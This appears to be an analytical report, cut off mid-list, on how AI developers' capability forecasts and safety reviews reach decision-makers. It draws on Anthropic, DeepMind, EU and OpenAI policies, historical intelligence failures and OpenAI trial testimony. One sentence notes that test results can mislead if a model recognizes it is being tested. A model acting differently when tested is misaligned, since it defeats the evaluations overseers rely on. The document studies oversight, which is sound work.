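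Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy weakened the consequences of a forecast as well as the duty to make one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. A credible forecast that the next level was six months away would therefore have set a six-month deadline for those safeguards. Under version 3.0, the same forecast might lead Anthropic to work faster, but it no longer sets a date after which the company must stop if the most demanding safeguards are not ready.

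Anthropic kept forecasting after it removed the clause that required it. The index it introduced with Mythos Preview, and the trend line it fitted to earlier models, are much more quantitative than the informal estimates of 2025. Forecasting at Anthropic seems to have improved, but nobody there now has to produce a forecast when it would be inconvenient, or show one to the people who decide.

The main new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe the threats it considers, the evidence about each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The heading "Looking forward" covers only plans for monitoring and reducing risk, not forecasts. Future capabilities come up in a comparison with competitors, which Anthropic has to make only if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be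 high and defends its own decision partly on the ground that others are creating the risk anyway.

Under version 3.0, the reports also cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This always includes any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model is in use. This is an improvement, because staff often discover what a model can do when they start working with it. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself determines that staff are already using such a model, and models still in training are not covered, however promising they are.

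Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust see the full version. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic hopes that publishing them will push staff to do work that might otherwise be neglected for commercial priorities. By April 2026 it had met one goal by starting a set of ambitious security research projects.

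A roadmap is a reasonable response to unreliable forecasts, because a company that cannot predict when it will need a safeguard can still build it on a schedule. But the schedule is fast enough only if the safeguard is ready by the time the capability arrives, and the policy does not require anyone to compare those two dates.

A forecast could still stop development in one situation. Anthropic commits to delaying as needed if it has built "or will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then proceed only with a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment depends on forecasts of both Anthropic's next model and its competitors' models. Several companies are close together, so clear evidence about competitors would be hard to get and the commitment will probably rarely apply. Anthropic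 clarified in April that it could also pause in other circumstances, but the clarification doesn't require it to.

A later change, in the July version of Anthropic's policy, requires the regular briefings for the Trust to cover model training as well as test results. A trustee could use a briefing to ask how capable the company expects the next model to be. This is the best opportunity the current policy gives for discussing a forecast, but someone has to raise the subject.

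In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to its complete Risk Reports. It had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. The rest see a version with a few redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. It gave no examples, but details of a new training method would fit that description. If such details are redacted, fewer employees could notice that a report had overlooked the best reason to expect a capability jump.

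### Early alarms and estimated dates

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, its version of capability thresholds. For each level, the company runs early-warning tests with a somewhat lower alert threshold, meant to trigger an alert when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In the framework's first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

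Whoever sets an alert threshold is forecasting how much models can improve between tests. For example, if the critical level corresponds to a score of 60 and the alert is set at 45, the alert gives advance notice as long as models gain less than 15 points between rounds. A model that jumps from 42 to 62 has already passed the critical level when it triggers the alert. The method works well when progress is steady but fails when capabilities jump. Testing more often helps, unless the gain comes all at once in a new model.

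Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety and security chapter must divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Each company includes these estimates in the framework it gives to the AI Office, which supervises the largest models.

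So the Code covers two of the points where the companies' own current rules are weakest, by requiring the company as a whole to produce the forecast and send it to an outside authority. A written estimate also lets the AI Office compare the forecast with later events. If a company wrote "2029 or later" and crossed the tier in 2027, the AI Office could ask what the company's researchers had believed at the time.

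The Code is much weaker on what companies must do with the estimate. Signatories must describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, but they only need to have them in place once a model reaches that tier. An estimate that this will happen next spring does not oblige anyone to start building the safeguards in the autumn. A company can also give a range too wide to be useful for planning. The requirement also does not ensure that the estimate comes from the people who know most, and a compliance team could write it without speaking to the researchers planning the next run.

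### Announced dates and risk assessments

Executives do make public forecasts, including some about the automation of AI research, the capability that worries safety teams most. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He acknowledged that the company might miss them. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government, which was preparing a national AI plan, that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems that would match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

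OpenAI's 2028 goal is close to one of its own danger levels, Critical self-improvement, which it defines as fully automated AI research. One sign would be an agent better than human research scientists. Another would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so meeting the 2028 goal could require it to stop.

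If that goal counts as a forecast, OpenAI has had about 29 months' notice, and its rule about models "forecasted to reach" Critical should apply as soon as OpenAI starts building the model in question. Otherwise, OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to produce a forecast that would count.

Under OpenAI's assessment rules, the Safety Advisory Group judges a model on all the available evidence. A member could bring up the 2028 goal, but the rules don't require the group to discuss it.

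Anthropic's safety policy likewise did not require its assessments to take the company's public estimate into account. The policy's forecasts extended only to the next round of tests, while the earliest date Anthropic gave the government was more than a year and a half away when it wrote. The estimate was for a system comparable to a Nobel Prize winner. Such a system would presumably be well past Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research at the time, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. So Anthropic publicly expected to cross one of its thresholds within about two years.

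In its February 2026 statement on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published the first of these before a threshold required it to. Doubt about the tests had prompted this precaution. Anthropic did not mention its 2025 estimate in explaining the decision, although the date it had announced, late 2026, was less than a year away.

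An obvious objection is that aims and public estimates are not risk findings. A company sets ambitious goals to motivate its staff and attract investors, and it may stress how close powerful AI is when it wants a government to act. Neither is evidence about what a particular model can do. If assessors had to treat such statements as evidence, an optimistic chief executive could force the company to restrict a harmless model, and executives would soon stop announcing dates, leaving the public less informed than it is now.

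This reply is convincing for the model under assessment. Altman's goal for 2028 had no bearing on whether a model was dangerous in 2025, and Anthropic was right to judge Opus 4.6 on its abilities. The reply is much less convincing for deciding when to start building safeguards, because that depends on when the company will need them. An internal goal is relevant to that decision even if it is optimistic, since it shows what the company is trying to build and how soon. A planner who gave the goal only a 20% chance of being met by March 2028 could still conclude that work on security should begin now.

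Anthropic has since given its own expectations a formal role in one place, the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In this second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report on the model if it publishes the report with significant redactions, and its commitment to delay when it is ahead of its competitors can apply.

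METR's October figures show how hard this would be to apply. Its central estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's index was just below twofold, but much of the interval was above that. METR compared the new pace with Anthropic's earlier pace, which only roughly matches the policy's baseline. The cause of the speed-up could also be disputed, since Anthropic had credited human researchers with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview.

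Acting on an expectation could also have caused a false alarm. Anthropic's steepest estimate in April exceeded the test's doubling requirement, but results from the next model contradicted it within two months. That is a fair argument for requiring evidence from more than one model.

Anthropic narrowed the definition in July, so the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has not specified how confident it must be before it "expects" a doubling, so two employees could accept the same estimate from METR and disagree about whether the company had met the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would have to decide between them.

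## Why do warnings fail to reach decision-makers in other organizations?

AI developers publish very few of the internal records that would show where a forecast stopped being passed on. Governments have released far more such records after military surprises and large accidents, often because an inquiry forced them to. For more than sixty years, researchers have used these records to study why organizations failed to act on warnings from their own members. They disagree about how much to blame confusing evidence, inattentive leaders, divided organizations and gradual changes in what people considered normal.

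### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington had correctly predicted many of Japan's moves. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) tries to explain why such a well-informed government failed to anticipate the attack.

In her terms, a signal is evidence of what an adversary intends to do, and noise is the surrounding evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In 1941 many messages pointed to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. The ones about the south were accurate, since Japan invaded Southeast Asia at the same time as it attacked Pearl Harbor, and they were noise only to someone trying to protect Hawaii.

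Secrecy made the signals harder to combine. The government restricted the decoded diplomatic messages, known as Magic, to a small group in Washington, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading them. The commanders in Hawaii were outside this group, and their staff could not decode the messages themselves. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor*, a machine for reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher had gone to Britain instead. Even in Washington, some messages arrived late. *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* attributes the delays partly to overloaded radio links, which forced listening stations to mail some intercepts, and partly to a shortage of people to process them.

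Expectations influenced which evidence people took seriously. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling described a tendency to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Planners who had never seriously considered an attack on Hawaii found the idea strange, took this as a sign that it was unlikely, and so saw no need to consider it. The Japanese fleet's radio silence might have changed their minds, but Blum and Paté-Cornell argue in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* that analysts misinterpreted it, even though it carried considerable information.

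Failures to pass on information only partly explain why the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the US Navy. According to *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), the navy's codebreakers were short of staff and concentrated on diplomatic messages. Some of the best evidence was in the Japanese navy's messages about its war plans and exercises, which nobody translated until 1945. Analysts learned a great deal from patterns in Japanese radio traffic, but commanders with no training in this method regarded the results as little better than rumor.

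### Warnings that leaders received

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that better organization cannot prevent such failures. He thought that the people who collect intelligence seldom make the most serious mistakes, analysts sometimes do, and the leaders who use their work most often do.

Betts's argument starts from the ambiguity of the evidence. A cautious analyst reports the ambiguity, so leaders can choose the interpretation that suits their existing policy. A bolder analyst may be right and still fail to persuade them. According to an E-International Relations essay on his theory, Betts considered poor communication the most common cause of failure, but preconceptions the most important and the hardest to correct.

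Betts also argued that most remedies cause new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, leaders can no longer tell serious threats from minor ones. An official devil's advocate may turn up a neglected argument, but colleagues can dismiss it because the advocate was assigned to make it. It is also hard to find a general rule. Telling leaders to rely on finished intelligence assessments over raw reports would have helped in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. The same rule would have done harm before the October 1973 war in the Middle East, when officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished assessments had played down the possibility of war.

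Leaders also have too much to read. Betts served briefly as a junior National Security Council staff member, and even in that post he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

Betts used "inevitable" to mean that some failures will always happen, and he accepted that modest reforms could make them rarer. He based his view that leaders are most often at fault on well-known cases, not on a count. Warnings that stop at a junior level are less likely to be recorded, so the historical record may overstate the share that reached leaders.

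### Clues that the CIA and FBI found and lost

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) traces warnings through the CIA and the FBI in the months before the September 11, 2001 attacks. Its most detailed account concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi.

| Date | What somebody knew | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | CIA officers watching an al Qaeda meeting in Malaysia learned that al-Mihdhar had a US visa. | Nobody put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watch list or told the FBI about the visa. |
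| March 2000 | The CIA learned that al-Hazmi had already entered the United States. | The CIA did not tell the FBI. |
| January 2001 | The CIA connected both men to a planner of the bombing of the warship USS Cole. | Again, nobody put them on the watch list. |
| June 2001 | A CIA analyst showed FBI agents in New York a photograph of al-Mihdhar. | The analyst gave them a name, but would not explain the CIA's interest. |
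| August 2001 | The CIA told the FBI that both men were probably in the country. | The FBI marked the search "routine" and gave it to one junior agent. |

The two men had lived openly in San Diego, where al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory and both had contact with an FBI informant.

Zegart blames how the agencies worked more than individual carelessness. Each CIA field office covered its own territory, and nobody was responsible for following suspects from one territory to the next. When al-Mihdhar, al-Hazmi and a third man flew from Malaysia to Thailand, they disappeared into Bangkok before the CIA's urgent messages arrived. Five days later, the head of the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden still believed officers were watching the men in Malaysia.

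CIA officers had no formal training in putting terrorists on watch lists, and one told investigators that it wasn't even the bin Laden unit's job. Zegart explained in a later essay for the Hoover Institution that FBI agents made their careers by winning convictions, so searching for two men who had not yet committed a crime was an undesirable assignment. A senior intelligence official told Zegart that "no one's career is ever ruined by being too restrictive about classified information."

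Zegart's account differs from Wohlstetter's because the CIA had already picked these signals out of the noise. It considered the Malaysia meeting important enough to send regular updates to the heads of the CIA and FBI and to the president's national security adviser. The signals then failed to get from one office to another.

Hindsight makes this story look simpler than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, then asked them to judge how likely each possible outcome was as if they did not know. They still rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than other participants did. An investigator who knows what al-Mihdhar did in September 2001 has the same difficulty judging how likely it looked beforehand.

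Zegart counts eleven opportunities for the CIA and twelve for the FBI to disrupt the September 11 plot, and treats their failure to use any of them as evidence of a deep organizational fault. This part of the argument is weak, because nobody would have compiled the list if an agent had used one of those opportunities to stop the attack. The individual cases are much stronger evidence, because they show who had a fact and which colleague did not get it.

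The essay for E-International Relations puts more of the blame on leaders. It notes that Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers knew about bin Laden, and concludes that the main failure was policy. This fits Zegart's evidence better than it seems to, because the general warning reached the White House but the useful details did not. On August 6, 2001, the CIA gave Bush a briefing entitled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". By Zegart's count, 82% of its words covered events from 1993 to 1999. The CIA left out al-Mihdhar's visa, al-Hazmi's arrival, and an FBI agent's suggestion that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools, which had gone no further than FBI headquarters. The briefing mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden, which Bush found heartening. FBI officials later admitted that the number was exaggerated.

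Officials also knew that the agencies needed to change. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming American intelligence. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268.

### Secrecy without anyone keeping a secret

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary divisions and procedures keep information from people who need it, even when nobody intends to hide anything. Specialists write reports in standard formats for particular readers, and they tend to leave out whatever does not fit the format.

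In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), Zegart applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis. Four American intelligence estimates between January and September 1962 played down the chance of a Soviet offensive base in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected from August that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles there, and repeatedly told President Kennedy's senior advisers so. The estimates did not mention his dissent. Zegart suggests they left it out because analysts worked from evidence to a judgment, while McCone had a hypothesis and was still looking for evidence. The analysts had some reason to doubt McCone, who often suspected the Soviets of aggression and was often wrong.

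A misunderstood rule also kept reports from the president. CIA analysts had to send any report that aerial photographs could verify to a separate photographic center before publishing it. Many took this to mean they could not mention offensive weapons without photographic proof. The president's daily intelligence summary included nothing about a possible offensive buildup until a spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14.

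Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather could endanger the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. Managers went ahead with the launch anyway.

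Vaughan found that engineers and managers had together come to accept the O-ring problem over several years. According to Columbia Magazine, engineers added a heat-resistant putty and made other repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She had initially expected to find that managers had broken the rules under pressure to keep to the schedule, which was the impression many people took from the presidential commission's report and the press coverage. But she told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, adds that knowledge was scattered among separate groups and that staff explained away unwelcome test results.

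Past safe flights were weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.95²⁴).

Challenger is hard to place among the four explanations. Managers heard the engineers' warning and went ahead, which looks like a case of "known and overruled", but on Vaughan's account they did not knowingly accept a high chance of disaster. They saw the problem as familiar and manageable, and the engineers lacked the data to show that cold made it much worse. The engineers needed a way to reopen a judgment that NASA had already made, so a faster route to the managers would not have helped.

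The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar process in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He called the years before an accident its "incubation period", when events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate without changing those beliefs. One of his main cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people. Residents had complained about the waste heaps for years, but the National Coal Board did not take outsiders' complaints seriously enough. Many residents also mistakenly attributed the danger to very wet waste, and they worried less once the board stopped dumping that waste there.

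### What survives a chain of handoffs

Information can also disappear gradually. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described how small losses and distortions add up as reports rise through a hierarchy. If each handoff keeps a share k of a message, n handoffs keep k^n. With five handoffs that each keep 80%, about a third of the message arrives:

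0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real organization. On the same assumptions, cutting the handoffs from five to two would preserve 64% of the message. Keeping all five but retaining 90% of the message at each would preserve 59%.

People who summarize a report choose what to leave out, whereas the formula assumes that every part of a message is equally likely to be lost. An alarming but uncertain possibility is easier to cut than a firm result. An engineer might write, "This probably works, but I haven't been able to test it in the cold," and a manager two levels up might read only that it works. The whole message can also be lost at a single handoff, as when the CIA failed to tell the FBI about al-Mihdhar's visa.

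A second route to decision-makers can make a warning more likely to reach them. If a warning has a 33% chance of arriving by one route, adding an equally good, independent route raises the chance to 55%. But routes are rarely independent, because the same belief may lead people on both to dismiss the warning.

Giving everyone access to the original reports would avoid handoffs but leave people with too much to read. By 2001, the National Security Agency was intercepting about 200 million messages and other signals a day and processing less than 1% of them. Wide access also makes leaks more likely. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many government employees could access. In a review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic (2007) lists the conflict between sharing and security among the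 dilemmas that no reform can remove.

Officials sometimes restrict information for worse reasons than security. Parker found that in 1931 the acting head of US naval intelligence returned $65,000 from a secret fund that had helped pay for codebreaking. In retaliation, the navy's chief barred the intelligence office from seeing any deciphered messages for about two years. The Pentagon later delayed Wohlstetter's book for five years by classifying it, although all her sources were unclassified.

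### How sure to be before warning

Somebody who suspects a danger must decide whether to report it now or wait for better evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell modeled this choice mathematically for an intelligence analyst. The analyst updates the probability of an attack as signals come in, and weighs the harm from a false alarm, the harm from a missed attack and the time needed to respond.

A simpler version leaves out the option of waiting. Let p be the probability of the event, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Warning is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, p × M, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × F. This gives:

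p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the analyst should warn whenever the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. This ratio is also an illustration, and a different one would change the threshold.

The formula assumes that a warning prevents all the harm. If it comes so late that people can prevent only a tenth of the harm, M counts for a tenth as much and the threshold rises to about 17%. Waiting usually makes an analyst more certain, but it also leaves less time to act on the warning.

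A 2% bar is uncomfortable in practice because an analyst who warned every time the probability was just above it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA had about 3,500 agent and refugee reports of missiles on the island. A presidential board later judged that 35, or 1%, pointed to the actual deployment. A report chosen at random would have fallen below the 2% bar, though several independent reports from the same area might together have passed it.

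False alarms also make people less likely to listen. Betts mentions that Israel's military command considered an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, so by October he could no longer effectively challenge the intelligence officers or persuade his colleagues, even though his warning was now correct. If the lost trust makes each false alarm five times as harmful, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to about 9%.

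Some apparent false alarms may be successful warnings. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is no longer possible, the prediction looks wrong. Never predicting trouble, on the other hand, can look very accurate. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, dismissed every forecast of war, and boasted of having been "only wrong twice".

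The right threshold for raising a warning may also be very different for an organization than the one its members apply. Schelling described a watchman who expects a reprimand for waking a superior. If a false alarm would harm the watchman personally as much as a missed attack, he will wait until an attack is more likely than not, even if the organization would want to hear about a 2% chance. Research on employee silence examines this problem directly.

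### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers share several of these conditions. They divide training, testing and security among specialists, and have commercial and security reasons to restrict knowledge of new methods. An unproven method can stay within a small team, as OpenAI's result at the mathematical olympiad shows. An employee who expects a capability jump before any test can confirm it is in much the same position as McCone in 1962. A company that has released several models without a disaster may also start to treat doubts about its tests as routine.

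The largest difference from the intelligence cases is that no outsider is trying to hide what the model can do. Japan hid its fleet and the Soviet Union hid its missiles, but an AI developer has the model, the training records and the staff who designed it. The developer can repeat a test or interview the people behind a new method, though test results can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

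An AI developer can also delay a training run or a release to gather better evidence and give busy leaders more time to consider it, whereas the United States could not postpone the attack on Pearl Harbor. Betts's case for inevitable failure is therefore weaker for AI developers, though his points about busy leaders and ambiguous evidence still apply.

In this respect NASA resembles an AI developer more than the CIA does, because NASA and its contractors had built the shuttle that failed and could have waited for a warmer day to launch it. But the shuttle's engineers knew which part worried them and had examined it after earlier flights. AI researchers often cannot predict which skills a new model will acquire, so it may be dangerous in a way that no earlier model was.

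A developer also bears most of the losses from an unnecessary delay, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous release. If its leaders count only the company's own losses, they will require a higher probability of harm before delaying than the public would want. A complete and timely warning could then reach them without changing their decision.

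## Did OpenAI's safety reviews hear about new models in time between 2022 and 2025?

Six episodes between 2022 and 2025 give outsiders a fairly detailed view of safety review at OpenAI. The reviewers often knew about the model, but other people tried to bypass them, gave them very little time or trusted other evidence more. There is no public evidence in any of the six episodes that someone forecast a capability jump and the forecast was then lost.

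In 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to approve models before release. From December 2023, the Safety Advisory Group assessed catastrophic risks under the first Preparedness Framework. Both are separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

| Episode | What happened | Kind of evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | Microsoft tested the model on Bing users before the safety board had reviewed it | Sworn testimony; Microsoft admitted it in 2024 | Not passed on |
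| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A director learned of the launch from Twitter | Sworn testimony | Not passed on |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman allegedly said that lawyers had exempted the model from review | Sworn testimony, some of it second-hand | None, if the review went ahead |
| GPT-4o, spring 2024 | Testers had about a week before a fixed launch date | Anonymous staff; admissions by an unnamed company representative | Known and overruled |
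| Shorter tests, spring 2025 | Some testers had days where earlier ones had months | Anonymous testers; OpenAI agreed that tests were faster | Known and overruled |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI released a sycophantic model although some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI's own account | Known and overruled, partly for lack of a rule |

### How far to trust the trial testimony

The sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, wanted the court to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, so no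 court has decided whether the testimony about safety reviews was accurate.

Several witnesses had reasons to favor one side. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, now runs a competing startup, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, was one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in the case in 2025. Another of the 12 told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

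Altman also testified under oath, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those months, Microsoft tested an early version on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this, but in June 2024 it confirmed to the New York Times that a small test had included results from an early version of the model.

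Campbell described the episode under oath in 2026. She conceded that the model itself posed little risk, but said that before OpenAI had a dangerous model, it needed procedures that people reliably followed. Her argument is reasonable, but it makes the episode evidence of a weak procedure rather than a near miss. She also rated the safety approach of Musk's company xAI below OpenAI's, according to Sarkari Forms' repost of Business Insider's trial coverage, so she was not simply taking Musk's side.

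OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missing approval by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that management had not brought it up, and that an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Hagey did not name the sources for this. When lawyers later questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about two other passages in the article, he confirmed one and corrected the other.

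GPT-4 was a real capability jump, and OpenAI knew by then how strong the model was. The safety board also had a rule that covered the case, but it didn't know that a partner was about to test the model with users. Under the four explanations, this is a failure to pass on information. A better forecast would not have helped, because the missing information was about a release, not about the model's capabilities. It is still unclear who at OpenAI, if anyone, knew of the test beforehand.

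### The director who learned of ChatGPT from Twitter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things."

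Toner had given much the same account in a 2024 podcast, though not under oath, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Zilis partly corroborated the account, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication," according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

Altman answered in general terms, testifying that there had been misunderstandings with the board, that he felt bad about them and that he "was not trying to deceive" it.

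The episode is good evidence that the directors were poorly informed, but weak evidence about safety review. Toner's testimony concerns the board of directors and does not establish whether the Deployment Safety Board had looked at ChatGPT. The underlying model was also not a large capability jump. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, outside developers could already use similar versions, and OpenAI called the launch a research preview. Few people at OpenAI seem to have expected ChatGPT's popularity. If Altman had told the directors about the launch in advance, he would probably have described a modest release.

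Even so, only the directors could overrule the chief executive, and they depended on him for information. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts, in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No," according to a report from The Verge copied by Techyes (2026). Sutskever, testifying about the same dispute, identified the model as Turbo.

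Murati checked what Altman had said with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that their accounts did not match. She then made sure that the model went through the safety board, according to AI Directory's summary of her testimony. If she is right, somebody tried to skip the review, or at least misreported the legal advice, but a senior colleague corrected it with one conversation and the decision to release Turbo was reviewed.

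Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different version, in which Altman released Turbo without any review. Murati is a much better source on this point, since she was there and had no obvious reason to invent a review that made OpenAI look better. KTVU reported that the judge had told jurors not to treat lawyers' questions and statements as facts. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side had hired, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that Molo's version was true.

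The story became less reliable as it moved up to the independent directors. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever, who was also a director, sent them a 52-page memo about Altman, with a section on what Altman had allegedly told Murati about the safety board. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. He admitted that he had known Altman's position on the review only second-hand, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." At the time of the deposition, he still did not know whether Turbo had gone through the safety board.

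Murati made a claim about one safety review to Sutskever, who passed it to the directors without checking it with anyone else. He also kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. This prevented Altman from suppressing the complaint, but also from correcting any mistakes in it.

Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have said different things to two people. KTVU's coverage of Altman's testimony includes no specific reply about Turbo. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related," a milder charge than Molo's.

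The argument for exempting Turbo was presumably that it resembled a model the safety board already knew. Exempting a model amounts to forecasting that it has no important new capabilities. This forecast is usually right for a cheaper version of an existing model, but without testing, nobody finds out when it is wrong.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date that leaders had set. The three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI invited staff to a party for the model before testing began, and the testers then fitted their evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. One of the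 three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of the preparedness team, whom the Post also did not name, confirmed much of this. The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it."

The same representative described a good deal of preparation:

- In April, having realized that time would be short, he spoke to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
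- A few weeks before the launch, the team began practice runs so that it could start as soon as it received the model.
- It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

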